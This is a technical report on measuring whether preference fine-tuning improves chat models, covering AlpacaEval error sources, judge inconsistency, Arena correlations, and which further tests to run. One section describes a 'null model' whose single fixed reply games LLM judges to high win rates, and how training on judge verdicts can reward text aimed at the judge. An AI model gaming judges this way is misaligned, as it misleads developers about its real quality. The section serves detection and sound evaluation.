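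The improvement was real, as the model rose 11 places with human voters and ranked first among models with fewer than 10 billion parameters. But its LC win rate greatly exaggerates its standing. Some of the discrepancy may come from the prompts, because visitors to the Arena ask whatever they like and AlpacaEval's questions are mostly simple. Another likely cause is that Meng and colleagues relied entirely on automatic measures during development. Choosing the version with the best automatic scores tends to favour traits that the automatic judges score highly, whether or not people prefer them.

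The choice of learning rate shows how much harm such a selection can do. After Meng and colleagues released SimPO versions of Llama 3, users reported that the models had become worse at other tasks. The researchers then trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct at three learning rates and tested it on MMLU and GSM, a set of school math problems.

| Learning rate | LC win rate | GSM | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| No SimPO training | 26.0% | 78.5% | 61.7% |
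| 4 × 10⁻⁷ | 38.8% | 77.9% | 62.6% |
| 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 44.6% | 77.0% | 62.3% |
| 10⁻⁶ (released version) | 53.7% | 57.4% | 54.9% |

The highest learning rate produced clearly the best LC win rate, but the model lost 21 points in mathematics and 7 in general knowledge. The middle learning rate achieved two thirds of the win-rate gain and lost only 1.5 points in mathematics. The Gemma model kept its mathematics and knowledge scores, so such losses are not inevitable, but AlpacaEval would not have shown whether they had occurred.

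The LC win rate also depends heavily on which preference model ranks the training replies. For the Llama model, switching from PairRM to a stronger preference model, ArmoRM, raised SimPO's LC win rate from 44.7% to 53.7% but did not change its score on MT-Bench, where a judge grades answers from 1 to 10. Meng and colleagues attribute the gain to better preference data. It may also have occurred because ArmoRM ranks replies more like AlpacaEval's judge does, and these scores can't distinguish between the two explanations.

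A developer can reduce this problem by using one judge and set of prompts to choose learning rates and checkpoints, and a different judge and set of prompts for the final comparison. Bai and colleagues similarly used a second preference model that supplied no training signal. Separating the judges works less well if they have similar preferences, so the final comparison should also include some human preference judgments.

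### A high score from one fixed reply

In *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks* (2024), Zheng, Pang and colleagues tested how high a model could score without answering the prompts. Their "null model", which gives the same irrelevant reply to every prompt, achieved an LC win rate of 86.5% on AlpacaEval 2.0, compared with 72.4% for the SimPO model. It also scored 83.0 on Arena-Hard-Auto and 9.55 out of 10 on MT-Bench.

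The judge's input includes the answers, so text in an answer can influence the verdict without being a good response to the prompt. Length control does not prevent this because it adjusts only for length. A high score is therefore not sufficient evidence of good answers, especially when the person reporting it benefits from it, though this does not imply that ordinary high scores are fraudulent.

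Anyone who read the null model's answers would notice the problem immediately, but the researchers warn that a language model could write less obvious cheating replies, and they call for measures to detect them. AlpacaEval's leaderboard labels a model "verified" when a maintainer has generated its answers and run the evaluation. This prevents people from submitting answers that their model did not write. The label would not by itself catch the null model, because that model does produce the winning reply.

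A developer is unlikely to create a null model by accident. The risk is greater when the model is trained on the judge's verdicts, because training then rewards any text the judge prefers, whether or not it helps the user. One simple check is to shuffle the model's answers so that each is paired with the wrong prompt, then run the judge again. Ordinary answers should now lose nearly every comparison, while a fixed reply would keep its score. This check can miss answers that address the prompt but also contain text aimed at the judge, so developers still need to read a random sample of answers, as well as some that won by the widest margin.

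## Deciding whether a difference in win rate is real

If a model's AlpacaEval win rate rises from 30% to 31% after fine-tuning, the gain could be due to evaluation error, which has four main sources.

| Source of error | What might have changed the result | How to measure it |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt sample | A different set of 805 prompts | Standard error, from a single run |
| Judge's inconsistency | The same judge, run again | Repeat the judging |
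| Choice of judge | A different judge | Have a second model judge the same answers |
| Training and decoding | A different random seed | Train again, or generate new answers |

The uncertainty from sampling prompts is the easiest to estimate. If a model wins 30% of 805 yes-or-no verdicts, the standard error is √(0.30 × 0.70 / 805) = 0.016, or 1.6 percentage points. The 95% interval is about two standard errors on either side, or roughly 27% to 33%. A one-point gain is therefore too small to show a real difference.

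The *AlpacaEval* package prints a standard error beside each win rate, calculated from how much the verdicts vary across prompts. On the version 1.0 leaderboard, the standard error is 1.5 points for Alpaca-7B, which won 26.5% of comparisons, and 0.7 for GPT-4, which won 95.3%. Version 2.0 averages probabilities, which vary less than plain wins and losses, so its standard error at the same win rate is usually somewhat smaller.

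The difference between two win rates has a larger standard error than either one. For two independent measurements near 30%, each with a standard error of 1.6 points, the standard error of the difference is √(1.6² + 1.6²), or about 2.3 points. A gain would have to reach about 4.5 points to be distinguishable from sampling error.

### Comparing two models on the same prompts

Two AlpacaEval runs are not independent, because both models answer the same prompts. Some prompts are easier to win than others, and a paired comparison removes most of that shared variation. The developer subtracts the old model's score from the new model's on each prompt, then calculates the standard error of the mean difference.

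In this invented example, both models face the same baseline:

| | New model wins | New model loses |
|---|---|---|
| Old model wins | 185 | 56 |
| Old model loses | 80 | 484 |

The old model wins 29.9% of the time and the new one 32.9%, a gain of 3.0 points. Only the 136 prompts on which the results differ say anything about which model is better. With b prompts that only the new model wins, c that only the old model wins, and n prompts in all, the standard error of the gain is

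√(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n = √(136 − 24²/805) / 805 ≈ 1.4 points

The 95% interval is about 0.1 to 5.8 points, so the gain is just distinguishable from zero. Treating the runs as independent would give an interval of −1.5 to 7.5, which includes zero. For version 2.0's probabilities, the developer can calculate the standard error by dividing the standard deviation of the 805 differences by √805.

Even with pairing, very small gains are hard to detect. At the same rate of disagreement, a one-point gain would need about 6,500 prompts to reach this threshold. AlpacaEval's developers found that 50 prompts were enough to separate most pairs of models on a short leaderboard for version 1.0, and 150 were enough for 74 of 78 pairs. But those models ranged from very weak to very strong, while a model may barely change after one training step.

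Choosing the checkpoint with the highest win rate also tends to overstate how good it is. If ten checkpoints are equally good and any two differ by chance as much as in the example, the highest-scoring one will look about 1.6 points better than average. This is another reason to use a fresh set of prompts for the final comparison.

The length-controlled (LC) win rate has further uncertainty, because it depends on an estimated length effect. In an ordinary linear regression, predicting the result at equal length multiplies the standard error by roughly

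√(1 + t̄² / s_t²)

where t̄ and s_t are the mean and standard deviation of the length variable, here the tanh of the scaled length difference. If both are 0.5, the standard error grows by a factor of 1.4. If the model's answers are nearly always longer, with a mean of 0.9 and a standard deviation of 0.1, it grows by a factor of nine. AlpacaEval's penalties on the coefficients prevent such wild estimates, but the standard error doesn't reflect the bias they introduce.

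A bootstrap gives a reasonable interval for the difference between two LC win rates. The developer draws 805 prompts at random with replacement, refits both models' regressions on that draw, records the difference, and repeats this perhaps 1,000 times. The interval is the range covered by the middle 95% of the recorded differences. This needs no new verdicts, but it ignores any error in AlpacaEval's stored estimates of prompt difficulty.

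### Running the same judge again

Developers often set a judge's temperature to zero and expect identical verdicts each time. Ayyagari tested this using answers from ten Google, Anthropic, Meta and Alibaba models. Each model answered every prompt once, and the judges evaluated those answers ten times. The main judge was Gemini 2.5 Pro, and the other three were Claude models.

The flip rate is the probability that two runs give different verdicts on the same comparison. If ten runs split seven to three, the verdicts differ in 21 of the 45 pairs of runs, so the flip rate is 47%. The table gives the average flip rates and how many of the nine pairs of neighbours on the ten-model leaderboard Ayyagari could not reliably separate.

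| Judge | Flip rate, AlpacaEval 2 | Flip rate, Arena-Hard | Unseparated pairs, AlpacaEval 2 | Unseparated pairs, Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 5.3% | 4.9% | 4 of 9 | 6 of 9 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.2% | 0.1% | 2 of 9 | 7 of 9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 9.7% | 5.2% | 4 of 9 | 6 of 9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | – | 3.6% | – | 7 of 9 |

Sonnet 4.6 has no AlpacaEval results because Ayyagari stopped that run early to limit costs. For Gemini, all the flips on AlpacaEval came from 13.5% of the comparisons, and within that group two runs disagreed 39% of the time. The flips probably have technical causes, such as rounding errors that depend on which other requests a server is processing, but the study did not isolate them.

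These flips had little effect on Gemini's overall results. The same models made up the top one, top three and top five in all ten runs, and no model's win rate against the baseline crossed 50%. One close pair did change places on AlpacaEval. Llama 4 Maverick, which averaged a 39.6% win rate, finished ahead of Llama 3.3 70B, which averaged 39.3%, in six runs and behind it in four.

A rough calculation shows that the flips add little to the standard error. If every verdict is a win or a loss, a flip rate of 5.3% implies an average variance of 0.053/2 per verdict. Over 805 prompts, that gives a standard error of √(0.0265/805), or about 0.6 points. The standard error of 1.6 points calculated earlier already includes this, because each verdict in a single run is one random draw. Averaging unlimited re-runs would reduce the 1.6 points only to 1.5. Re-runs help more in a paired comparison, where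 they could reduce the 1.4 points in the example to about 1.2.

Ayyagari's bootstrap supports this. Each of its 20,000 resamples drew prompts jointly for two neighbouring models and picked one of the ten runs for each prompt. A pair counted as unseparated if the models kept their order in fewer than 95% of the resamples. On AlpacaEval, removing the judge's randomness left the number of unseparated pairs unchanged for all three judges. A leaderboard of more closely matched models would have more unseparated pairs.

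The flip rates may not apply to AlpacaEval's official judge. Ayyagari's judges wrote out reasoning and then named a winner or a tie, whereas the official judge's score is a probability. If that probability moves from 51% to 49%, a verdict that only names a winner flips, but the official score barely changes.

By default, the AlpacaEval package reuses stored verdicts, so a second run of this test would look perfectly consistent unless it used a new cache location. Ayyagari did not disable the cloud provider's caching and so treats the measured flip rates as lower bounds. Caching could also explain part of Haiku's high consistency.

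### Changing the judge

Changing the judge had a larger effect than re-running it. Ayyagari listed 15 orderings that one would expect between pairs of models, mostly because a company sells one model as better than another or because a public leaderboard ranks it higher. Twelve held in every run with Gemini as the judge, but only eight held in every run with every available judge. Six of the 15 used AlpacaEval:

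| Expected ordering | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 above Claude Haiku 4.5 | 10 of 10 runs | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro above Llama 4 Maverick | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash above Flash-Lite | 10 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| Llama 4 Maverick above Llama 3.3 70B | 6 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Qwen3-235B above Qwen3-Next-80B | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
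| Claude Opus 4.5 above Qwen3-235B | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |

The Flash comparison shows the danger of relying on one judge. Gemini gave the same result ten times, but Haiku gave the opposite result ten times, so consistent results from one judge are not conclusive. In the last two rows, the judges agree, and the expectation may have been wrong. Eight of the 15 orderings hold under the strict criterion that a single contrary run counts as a failure. Ten hold if each judge's majority result counts instead.

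Ayyagari ranked the models by raw win rate, so answer length could explain some of these results. To check this, he recalculated the six AlpacaEval orderings in two ways. One used only prompts where the model's answer was within 25% of the baseline's length, and the other used a logistic regression to estimate the result at equal length. Qwen3-Next-80B stayed ahead of Qwen3-235B under both methods. Opus 4.5's result against Qwen3-235B depended on the method and the judge, probably because its answers were 43% shorter. In the Flash comparison, the regression reversed Haiku's preference, but using only answers of similar length did not.

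The judges agreed more about the whole AlpacaEval ranking than these examples suggest. Any two judges ordered only about one to three of the 45 pairs of models differently. On Arena-Hard, Gemini and Sonnet 4.6 disagreed on 13 pairs. That figure is less certain because a length limit cut off about 13% of the answers, and judges may treat incomplete answers differently.

The study always put the baseline's answer first, so any preference for one position would have affected every comparison in the same way. It also ran Gemini with the smallest reasoning budget available, which may have made Gemini's judgments more or less consistent than usual. Still, the disagreements are frequent enough that a small gain needs support from at least two judges, preferably from different companies.

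### Repeating the training

The calculations so far treat the trained model as fixed, so they can show only that one checkpoint beats another. Showing that a training method works also requires several training runs with different random seeds.

Suppose three runs of a method produce gains of 0.5, 2.0 and 3.5 points. The average is 2.0 and the standard error is 0.9, but with only three runs the 95% interval stretches from −1.7 to 5.7. Judging thousands more answers from one of those models would not narrow it much. Decoding at a temperature above zero adds a smaller amount of randomness, which developers can measure without retraining by generating a second set of answers from the same checkpoint.

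### Correcting a win rate with human labels

More prompts and re-runs make a win rate more precise, but they can't remove a judge's systematic errors. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) estimates these errors from a small set of human labels and corrects the win rate for them.

The method needs two quantities. Let q₁ be how often the judge picks the evaluated model when people prefer that model, and q₀ how often it picks the baseline when people prefer the baseline. If people prefer the evaluated model on a share θ of prompts, the judge's expected win rate is

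p = q₁θ + (1 − q₀)(1 − θ)

Solving for θ gives the corrected win rate:

θ = (p + q₀ − 1) / (q₀ + q₁ − 1)

Suppose q₁ is 0.9, q₀ is 0.7 and the judge reports a win rate of 42%. The corrected win rate is (0.42 + 0.7 − 1) / 0.6 = 20%. The judge wrongly credited the model with 30% of the comparisons in which people preferred the baseline. Since the model usually lost, those errors more than doubled its score. At a true win rate of 75%, the two kinds of error would cancel, and above that the judge would underrate the model.

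The correction makes the estimate less precise. If the developer estimated q₁ and q₀ from 100 human labels each and the judge compared answers to 805 prompts, Lee and colleagues' formula gives a 95% interval of about 5% to 32%. More than 80% of the variance comes from the human labels, so adding prompts would narrow the interval very little.

Their test on six models from Chatbot Arena shows the same trade-off. The correction reduced the average bias for all six, but the intervals were 18 to 27 points wide. With Gemini 3 Flash as the judge, the correction raised the share of trials that recovered the exact human ranking from 0% to 37%. With GPT-4.1, whose uncorrected ranking was already good, it lowered that share from 86% to 46%, though it raised the share when the set of human labels was larger.

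Estimating the win rate directly from all the human labels, without a judge, can also be better. On the Arena data, this would have been more precise than the corrected method with any of the seven judges tested. But the corrected method did better at estimating GPT-4's win rate on AlpacaEval with GPT-4.1-mini as the judge.

For fine-tuning, the main difficulty is that the method assumes the judge has the same error rates on the labelled examples as on the test. Training may make answers longer or more like the judge's own, which could change both error rates. A developer should therefore collect labels for the old and new models separately. Using the same q₁ and q₀ for both would widen the gap between their win rates without changing their order, and would increase the standard error by at least the same factor. The method also treats people's choices as correct. It needs yes-or-no verdicts,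 so AlpacaEval 2.0's probabilities have to be rounded first.

### The original judge is no longer available

The official AlpacaEval 2.0 judge runs on gpt-4-1106-preview, which developers can no longer call through OpenAI's standard interface. OpenAI's *Deprecations* page listed the model both as shut down on 26 March 2026 and as due to shut down on 23 October. A contributor to the *Deprecation notice* thread noticed the duplicate and wrote that the model was already unavailable. Both dates have passed, and by 18 November OpenAI had removed the model from its list of upcoming shutdowns.

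Some software may hide the change. Make's *OpenAI model deprecations on March 26, 2026* explains that the automation platform redirects requests for several retired models, including gpt-4-1106-preview, to GPT-4.1. A workflow could therefore keep producing scores under the old judge's name. The documentation for the evaluation tool EvalScope still lists gpt-4-1106-preview as the default judge. Developers should record the model name returned with each verdict and compare it with the one they requested.

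The public leaderboard is older still. Klu dates its last update to 27 December 2024, which matches the latest code change that Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source projects, had recorded as of March 2025. The code has changed since then, most recently around 9 August 2025 according to OpenTrain, which assesses how easily others can run research code. The package gained its GPT-4.1 judge at about the same time.

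That replacement will not last long, since OpenAI plans to shut down GPT-4.1 on 14 January 2027. The package also includes a judge based on Llama 3 70B, whose weights are public, so no company can withdraw it. In the version 1.0 validation, this judge agreed with the crowdworkers' majority 67.5% of the time, compared with 69.2% for GPT-4. It was more consistent than GPT-4, but when the answers clearly differed in length, it chose the longer one 79% of the time, compared with 68% for GPT-4. Developers can also use a newer model as the judge by writing a short configuration file.

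Changing the judge means rescoring the comparison models too. In version 1.0, switching the judge from GPT-4 to ChatGPT raised the AlpacaFarm PPO model's win rate by 19 points. A developer who compares a new judge's score with an old leaderboard entry could mistake such a shift for progress.

Re-judging is fairly easy because the project publishes its models' answers, and the package's `make_leaderboard` command can judge many sets of answers at once. The most useful models to compare against are the model before fine-tuning and a few models of known quality. AlpacaEval estimated the prompt difficulties used in the LC win rate from the old judge's verdicts, so developers who switch judges should re-estimate them from the new verdicts or compare answers of similar length instead.

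### The baseline is getting old

The baseline's stored answers can still be used now that the model is retired, but they have become too easy to beat. The best ordinary entry on the official leaderboard has an LC win rate of 78.5%. In Ayyagari's length-adjusted results, with Haiku as the judge, even Google's cheaper models, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Flash-Lite, had win rates of about 86% and 85%.

Improvements are harder to detect when the win rate is already high. Suppose fine-tuning improves a model by 0.2 points on the Bradley–Terry scale. If the model started at 50% against the baseline, its win rate would rise by 5.0 points, to 55%. If it started at 88%, the same improvement would add only 2.0 points. The standard error also shrinks near 100%, but not by as much. If the two runs are treated as independent, the gain is about 2.0 standard errors when starting from 50% and 1.3 when starting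 from 88%.

The simplest remedy is to use the model before fine-tuning as the baseline. The package accepts any file of answers as `reference_outputs`, so the judge can compare the new model directly with the old one. In the example, the new model would win about 55% of the time however strong the old one was, with a standard error of 1.8 points. This result isn't comparable with published AlpacaEval scores, but it shows more directly whether fine-tuning improved the model. AlpacaEval's stored prompt difficulties don't apply to this comparison, because they measure how hard it is to beat GPT-4 Turbo.

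### What to report

A claim that fine-tuning raised a win rate should come with at least the following:

- The exact judge, its prompt and settings, the date of the run, and the package version.
- The baseline, and the settings used to generate the old and new models' answers.
- Raw and LC win rates for both models, with average answer lengths.
- The paired difference with a 95% interval, the number of prompts, and the number of missing verdicts.
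- Results from a second judge, preferably from another company.
- The flip rate from repeated runs with the cache off. Ayyagari recommends at least five.
- The number of training runs, and how many checkpoints the developer tried before choosing one.
- For a bias-corrected win rate, the number of human labels, both estimated error rates, and the uncorrected figure.
- The saved answers and individual verdicts, so that others can repeat the analysis with a different judge.

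## Agreement with human rankings, and which other tests to run

When Dubois and colleagues introduced length control, AlpacaEval's ranking of models correlated at 0.98 with Chatbot Arena's. Many papers still cite that figure as the reason to trust the test, but later measurements are much lower.

### Later correlations

Liu, Liu and Cohan (2025), in *On Evaluating LLM Alignment by Evaluating LLMs as Judges*, compared several automatic tests with the Arena's April 2025 ranking of 23 models. They mainly used the style-controlled ranking, which adjusts the human votes for length and formatting. The table gives Spearman correlations.

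| Test | Style-controlled Arena | Ordinary Arena | Style-controlled Arena, test averaged with IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | 0.919 | 0.893 | – |
| Arena-Hard | 0.905 | 0.936 | 0.946 |
| MixEval-Hard | 0.816 | 0.727 | 0.900 |
| AlpacaEval, raw | 0.761 | 0.839 | 0.891 |
| AlpacaEval, LC | 0.746 | 0.815 | 0.925 |

For the last column, the researchers averaged each model's rank on the other test with its rank on IFEval, a separate test of 541 prompts with instructions that a program can check, such as a word limit. AlpacaEval's LC win rate has a correlation of 0.746 by itself and 0.925 when combined with IFEval, but IFEval alone reaches 0.919.

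Length control did not improve agreement with human rankings here, even when the human ranking also controlled for length. The raw win rate agreed slightly better, but a gap of 0.015 across 23 models means very little. Some of the LC results are plainly odd. Gemini 1.5 Flash came first with 57.0%, although human voters ranked it 41st. Qwen2 72B, which voters ranked 73rd, scored 48.7%, ahead of Claude 3.5 Sonnet (18th, 46.5%) and Llama 3.1 405B (22nd, 39.2%).

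All the tests agreed with the Arena less than their developers had reported, and agreement fell most for AlpacaEval and MixEval. Liu and colleagues think this is because they tested stronger models, which are harder to tell apart. Their published scores support this explanation. Among the 12 models voters ranked highest, the correlation is about 0.34 for the LC win rate and 0.62 for Arena-Hard. Twelve models are too few for a precise estimate, but much of AlpacaEval's overall agreement evidently comes from separating strong models from weak ones.

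AlpacaEval's prompts are part of the reason it agrees less well with human rankings. In *Re-evaluating Automatic LLM System Ranking for Alignment with Human Preference*, Gao, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested 18 models on both AlpacaEval's and Arena-Hard's prompts, with the same judges and the same ways of counting verdicts. Arena-Hard's prompts always gave better agreement with Chatbot Arena. With GPT-4o as the judge and a plain choice between two answers, the correlation was 0.94 for Arena-Hard's prompts and 0.88 for AlpacaEval's.

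### Why a high correlation says little about two checkpoints

A developer who has just run DPO wants to know whether one model is better than a closely related one. Gao and colleagues note that automatic tests are often used for this, and they measured how well the tests perform on closely matched models.

Kendall's τ is the share of model pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. With AlpacaEval's prompts and GPT-4o as the judge, τ fell by 0.25 when the comparison included only pairs whose Arena ratings differed by no more than about 40 points. This means the share of pairs that the test put in the wrong order rose by about 12.5 percentage points. The comparison excluded pairs that human votes could not separate. At a gap of 40 points, people prefer the higher-rated model about 56% of the time.

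Don-Yehiya, Yehudai and colleagues (2026), in *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection*, also found weak agreement with human rankings for newer models. They ranked 22 models on Arena-Hard v2.0, using each model in turn as the baseline and DeepSeek-V3 as the judge. The average τ with the human ranking was 0.48, so the two rankings agreed on about 74% of pairs, compared with 50% by chance. Having the judge compare every model directly with every other raised τ only to 0.495, so the weak agreement comes more from the judge's disagreement with people than from the use of a single baseline.

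A simple model explains why the same test can look good across many models and bad across a few similar ones. Suppose a test's score is a model's true strength plus an unrelated error. The correlation between score and strength is then

σ_true / √(σ_true² + σ_error²)

where σ_true is the spread of the models' true strengths and σ_error the spread of the errors. If strengths vary by 12 points and errors by 4, the correlation is 0.95. Among models whose strengths vary by only 2 points, the same errors give a correlation of 0.45.

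Comparing two checkpoints of one model does have an advantage, because many of the judge's errors affect both. If a judge is biased toward the base model's vocabulary, both checkpoints benefit and the effect cancels out. But preference training changes length, formatting and tone, which also sway judges, and those errors don't cancel.

IFEval's result is another reason to interpret correlations with human rankings cautiously. Its word-counting program ranked the 23 models more like people did than AlpacaEval's judge did, presumably because capable models are better at most things, including following instructions. Training a model to count words would raise its IFEval score without making people like its answers more.

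### Limits of Chatbot Arena as the standard

Judging a benchmark by these correlations also assumes that the Arena's ranking is right. Liu and colleagues use it for lack of a better alternative and say that it is not a true gold standard.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that a few large companies had tested many private versions of their models on the Arena and could choose which scores to publish. Meta tested 27 before releasing Llama 4. If 27 versions were equally good, the highest-scoring one would score about two standard errors above its true strength. Arena, as the site is now called, replied that any developer may submit as many private versions as it has capacity for, and that larger companies submit more because they build more. That answers the charge of favouritism, but picking the best of many noisy scores still inflates the result.

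A company can also tune a model to win votes. Willison (2025) quotes the Arena as saying that Meta should have made it clearer that its Llama 4 entry was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". The Arena's policy, last updated in April (Arena, 2026), requires a developer to confirm in writing that a pre-release model is identical to the one it will release, and the Arena removes the model from the leaderboard if they differ. This rule should prevent similar confusion, but it doesn't stop a company from releasing a model tuned for votes.

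Singh and colleagues estimate that OpenAI and Google received about 20% and 19% of the Arena's data, while 83 open-weight models together received about 30%. In their experiment, raising the share of Arena data in a model's training mix from 0% to 70% increased its Arena-Hard win rate from 23.5% to 49.9%. Arena-Hard takes its prompts from the Arena, so a company with a lot of Arena data can improve its results on both, which makes agreement between them weaker evidence of general quality. Singh and colleagues also found that the Arena had silently removed 205 of 243 public models, which can make the remaining ratings less reliable. The researchers acknowledge that several of them work for Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard.

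*Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences* (2025) found that removing very few votes can change which models rank highest, and describes earlier work in which a few hundred manipulated votes out of 1.7 million had a similar effect. The Arena also sells evaluations to the companies it ranks, and Constantin (2026), in *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses*, reports annualised revenue of $100 million. This commercial interest doesn't show that the rankings are biased, but it is a reason to want independent checks.

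*AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) studied about 1.26 million votes from May 2023 to August 2024 on pairs of models that had not changed. The share of voters who called both answers bad rose by 1.7 percentage points a month, but among votes that picked a winner, the stronger model's share showed no trend in 2024. Voters' comparisons between models therefore seem to have been fairly stable, but a high rank doesn't establish that people find a model's answers acceptable.

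Agreement with human rankings also doesn't establish that the answers are true or safe. *Who Defines "Best"?* (2026) argues that preference voting rewards answers that seem helpful and is only a weak check on factual correctness, honesty and safety. AlpacaEval would have the same gaps even if its rankings correlated perfectly with the Arena's.

### Tests for what HH and AlpacaEval miss

Neither the HH dataset nor AlpacaEval adequately tests the five behaviours below. These tests are most informative when run on the model both before and after fine-tuning, with the same settings.

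| Behaviour | Test | How it scores | What it adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factual accuracy | SimpleQA, from OpenAI | A model compares each short answer with a known one and marks it correct, incorrect or not attempted | Whether training made the model guess more confidently |
| Long conversations | MultiChallenge, from Scale AI | A judge answers a specific yes-or-no question about the last reply in each conversation | Whether the model remembers earlier instructions and avoids contradicting itself |
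| Hard technical tasks | Arena-Hard v2.0 | A judge compares answers with a baseline's on 500 difficult requests, with 250 creative-writing prompts besides | Harder programming and mathematics than AlpacaEval has |
| Misuse by way of tools | AgentHarm, from the UK's AI Safety Institute and Gray Swan | Graders check whether the model refuses a harmful task and, if not, how many of its steps it completes | Harm from actions, which the HH conversations don't cover |
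| Exaggerated refusal | XSTest | Raters sort replies into full answers, partial refusals and full refusals | Separate refusal rates for unsafe prompts and for safe ones that look unsafe |

SimpleQA is useful after training on HH because crowdworkers often rewarded confident answers without checking them. Developers should report both the share of questions the model attempted and the share of those attempts that were right, because a model that guesses more can give more correct answers while also giving more false ones.

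MT-Bench is an older alternative for testing conversation, but it has only two turns, and scores are already close to the maximum, averaging 9.58 out of 10 in Ayyagari's tests.

Arena-Hard was still in use in 2026, both in version 2.0 and in the original version that Ayyagari tested. Like AlpacaEval, it is biased by style, so a gain on it should be confirmed on a test with known answers, such as *LiveBench* (2024), which had a correlation of 0.91 with the Arena when it was released. Some models did noticeably better on one test than another. Both GPT-4 models, for instance, were much stronger on Arena-Hard, where the judge was also a GPT-4 model.

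XSTest matters most for anyone who trained on the harmlessness data. Developers should have people or a capable model classify the replies instead of searching them for "sorry". AgentHarm is only useful for models that can use tools. Its tasks date from 2024, and any fixed public set becomes less informative as attackers find new methods and developers train against the old ones. A developer who plans to release a model therefore also needs people to try current attacks on it.

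IFEval is worth adding because it costs almost nothing to run and has no judge whose preferences could affect the scores. It is most useful for small models, since nine of the 23 models that Liu and colleagues tested already scored above 85%.

### A worked case

Suppose a developer trains a chat model with DPO on the HH dataset and gets these results:

| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Preference accuracy | 60% | 68% |
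| Raw win rate | 22% | 31% |
| LC win rate | 24% | 23% |
| Average answer length | 1,500 characters | 2,400 characters |

The 60% can't be an implicit-reward accuracy with the starting model as the reference, since that measure has no meaningful value before training. The developer probably compared the replies' plain probabilities or used an earlier model as the reference. Either way, a gain of eight points on the 2,354 helpful base test pairs is far too large to be chance. The model has learned to rank replies more as the crowdworkers did, but this doesn't show whether the replies it writes have improved.

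The rise in the raw win rate is also real, at about four standard errors, so AlpacaEval's judge does pick the new answers more often. The LC win rate fell by one point, with a 95% interval at least as wide as −5 to +3, so it shows neither improvement nor harm. Most likely, the raw win rate rose mainly because the model wrote 60% more. Park and colleagues saw similar growth in length when they trained on this dataset.

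The length correction is worth checking, however. The baseline's answers average about 2,050 characters, so the old model's were about 550 characters shorter and the new model's about 350 longer. The correction added only two points to the old model's score but subtracted eight from the new model's. If the judge had rewarded length equally in both runs, the old model should have received the larger adjustment. The judge's verdicts on the new answers may depend more on length, or one of the regressions may be unreliable. Given that uncertainty, the corrected scores could miss a small improvement in quality.

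The easiest next step is to compare the saved verdicts on the two models, using only prompts where both models' answers are close to the baseline's in length.

The most revealing test is to tell the old model to answer in more detail, aiming for about 2,400 characters, and run AlpacaEval again. If it also wins about 31% of the time, one sentence in the prompt raises the win rate as much as the training did, at least with this judge. If its win rate stays near 22%, the training probably did something more.

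The developer should then compare the old and new models' answers directly at similar lengths, with judges from two companies. Don-Yehiya and colleagues recommend direct comparisons when there are only two or three models. If the new model wins clearly with both judges, the LC win rate missed an improvement. If it wins about half the time, the training mostly added length. A blind comparison by the product's own users would be even better evidence and would provide the human labels required for Lee and colleagues' correction.

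None of this would reveal a loss of accuracy or a rise in refusals. Before keeping the new model, the developer should run SimpleQA, IFEval and XSTest on both versions and report preference accuracy separately for the helpfulness and harmlessness pairs. If the only gain is extra length, a sensible next step is to retrain with Park and colleagues' length correction.

### Matching claims to evidence

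| Claim about a fine-tuned model | Evidence it needs | What is not enough |
|---|---|---|
| It learned from the HH pairs | Higher preference accuracy on unseen pairs, for each part of the dataset, with the measure named | A lower training loss |
| A judge prefers its answers to the old model's | A direct comparison on the same prompts, with a 95% interval and a second judge | A higher score than an old leaderboard entry |
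| Its answers are better, not just longer | A win at similar lengths, along with raw and LC win rates and average lengths | A higher raw win rate |
| People prefer it | Blind choices by people like its intended users | A test's correlation with Chatbot Arena |
| It is more accurate | Tests with known answers, including how often it declines to answer | A judge's preference |
| It handles long conversations better | A multi-turn test such as MultiChallenge | AlpacaEval, where every prompt is a single message |
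| It is better at hard technical work | Arena-Hard v2.0, plus a test with known answers | A gain on AlpacaEval's mostly simple prompts |
| It is safer | Fewer harmful answers and actions under current attacks, without more refusals of harmless requests | Higher accuracy on the harmlessness pairs |
| The training method works | Gains over several training runs with different random seeds | One good checkpoint |
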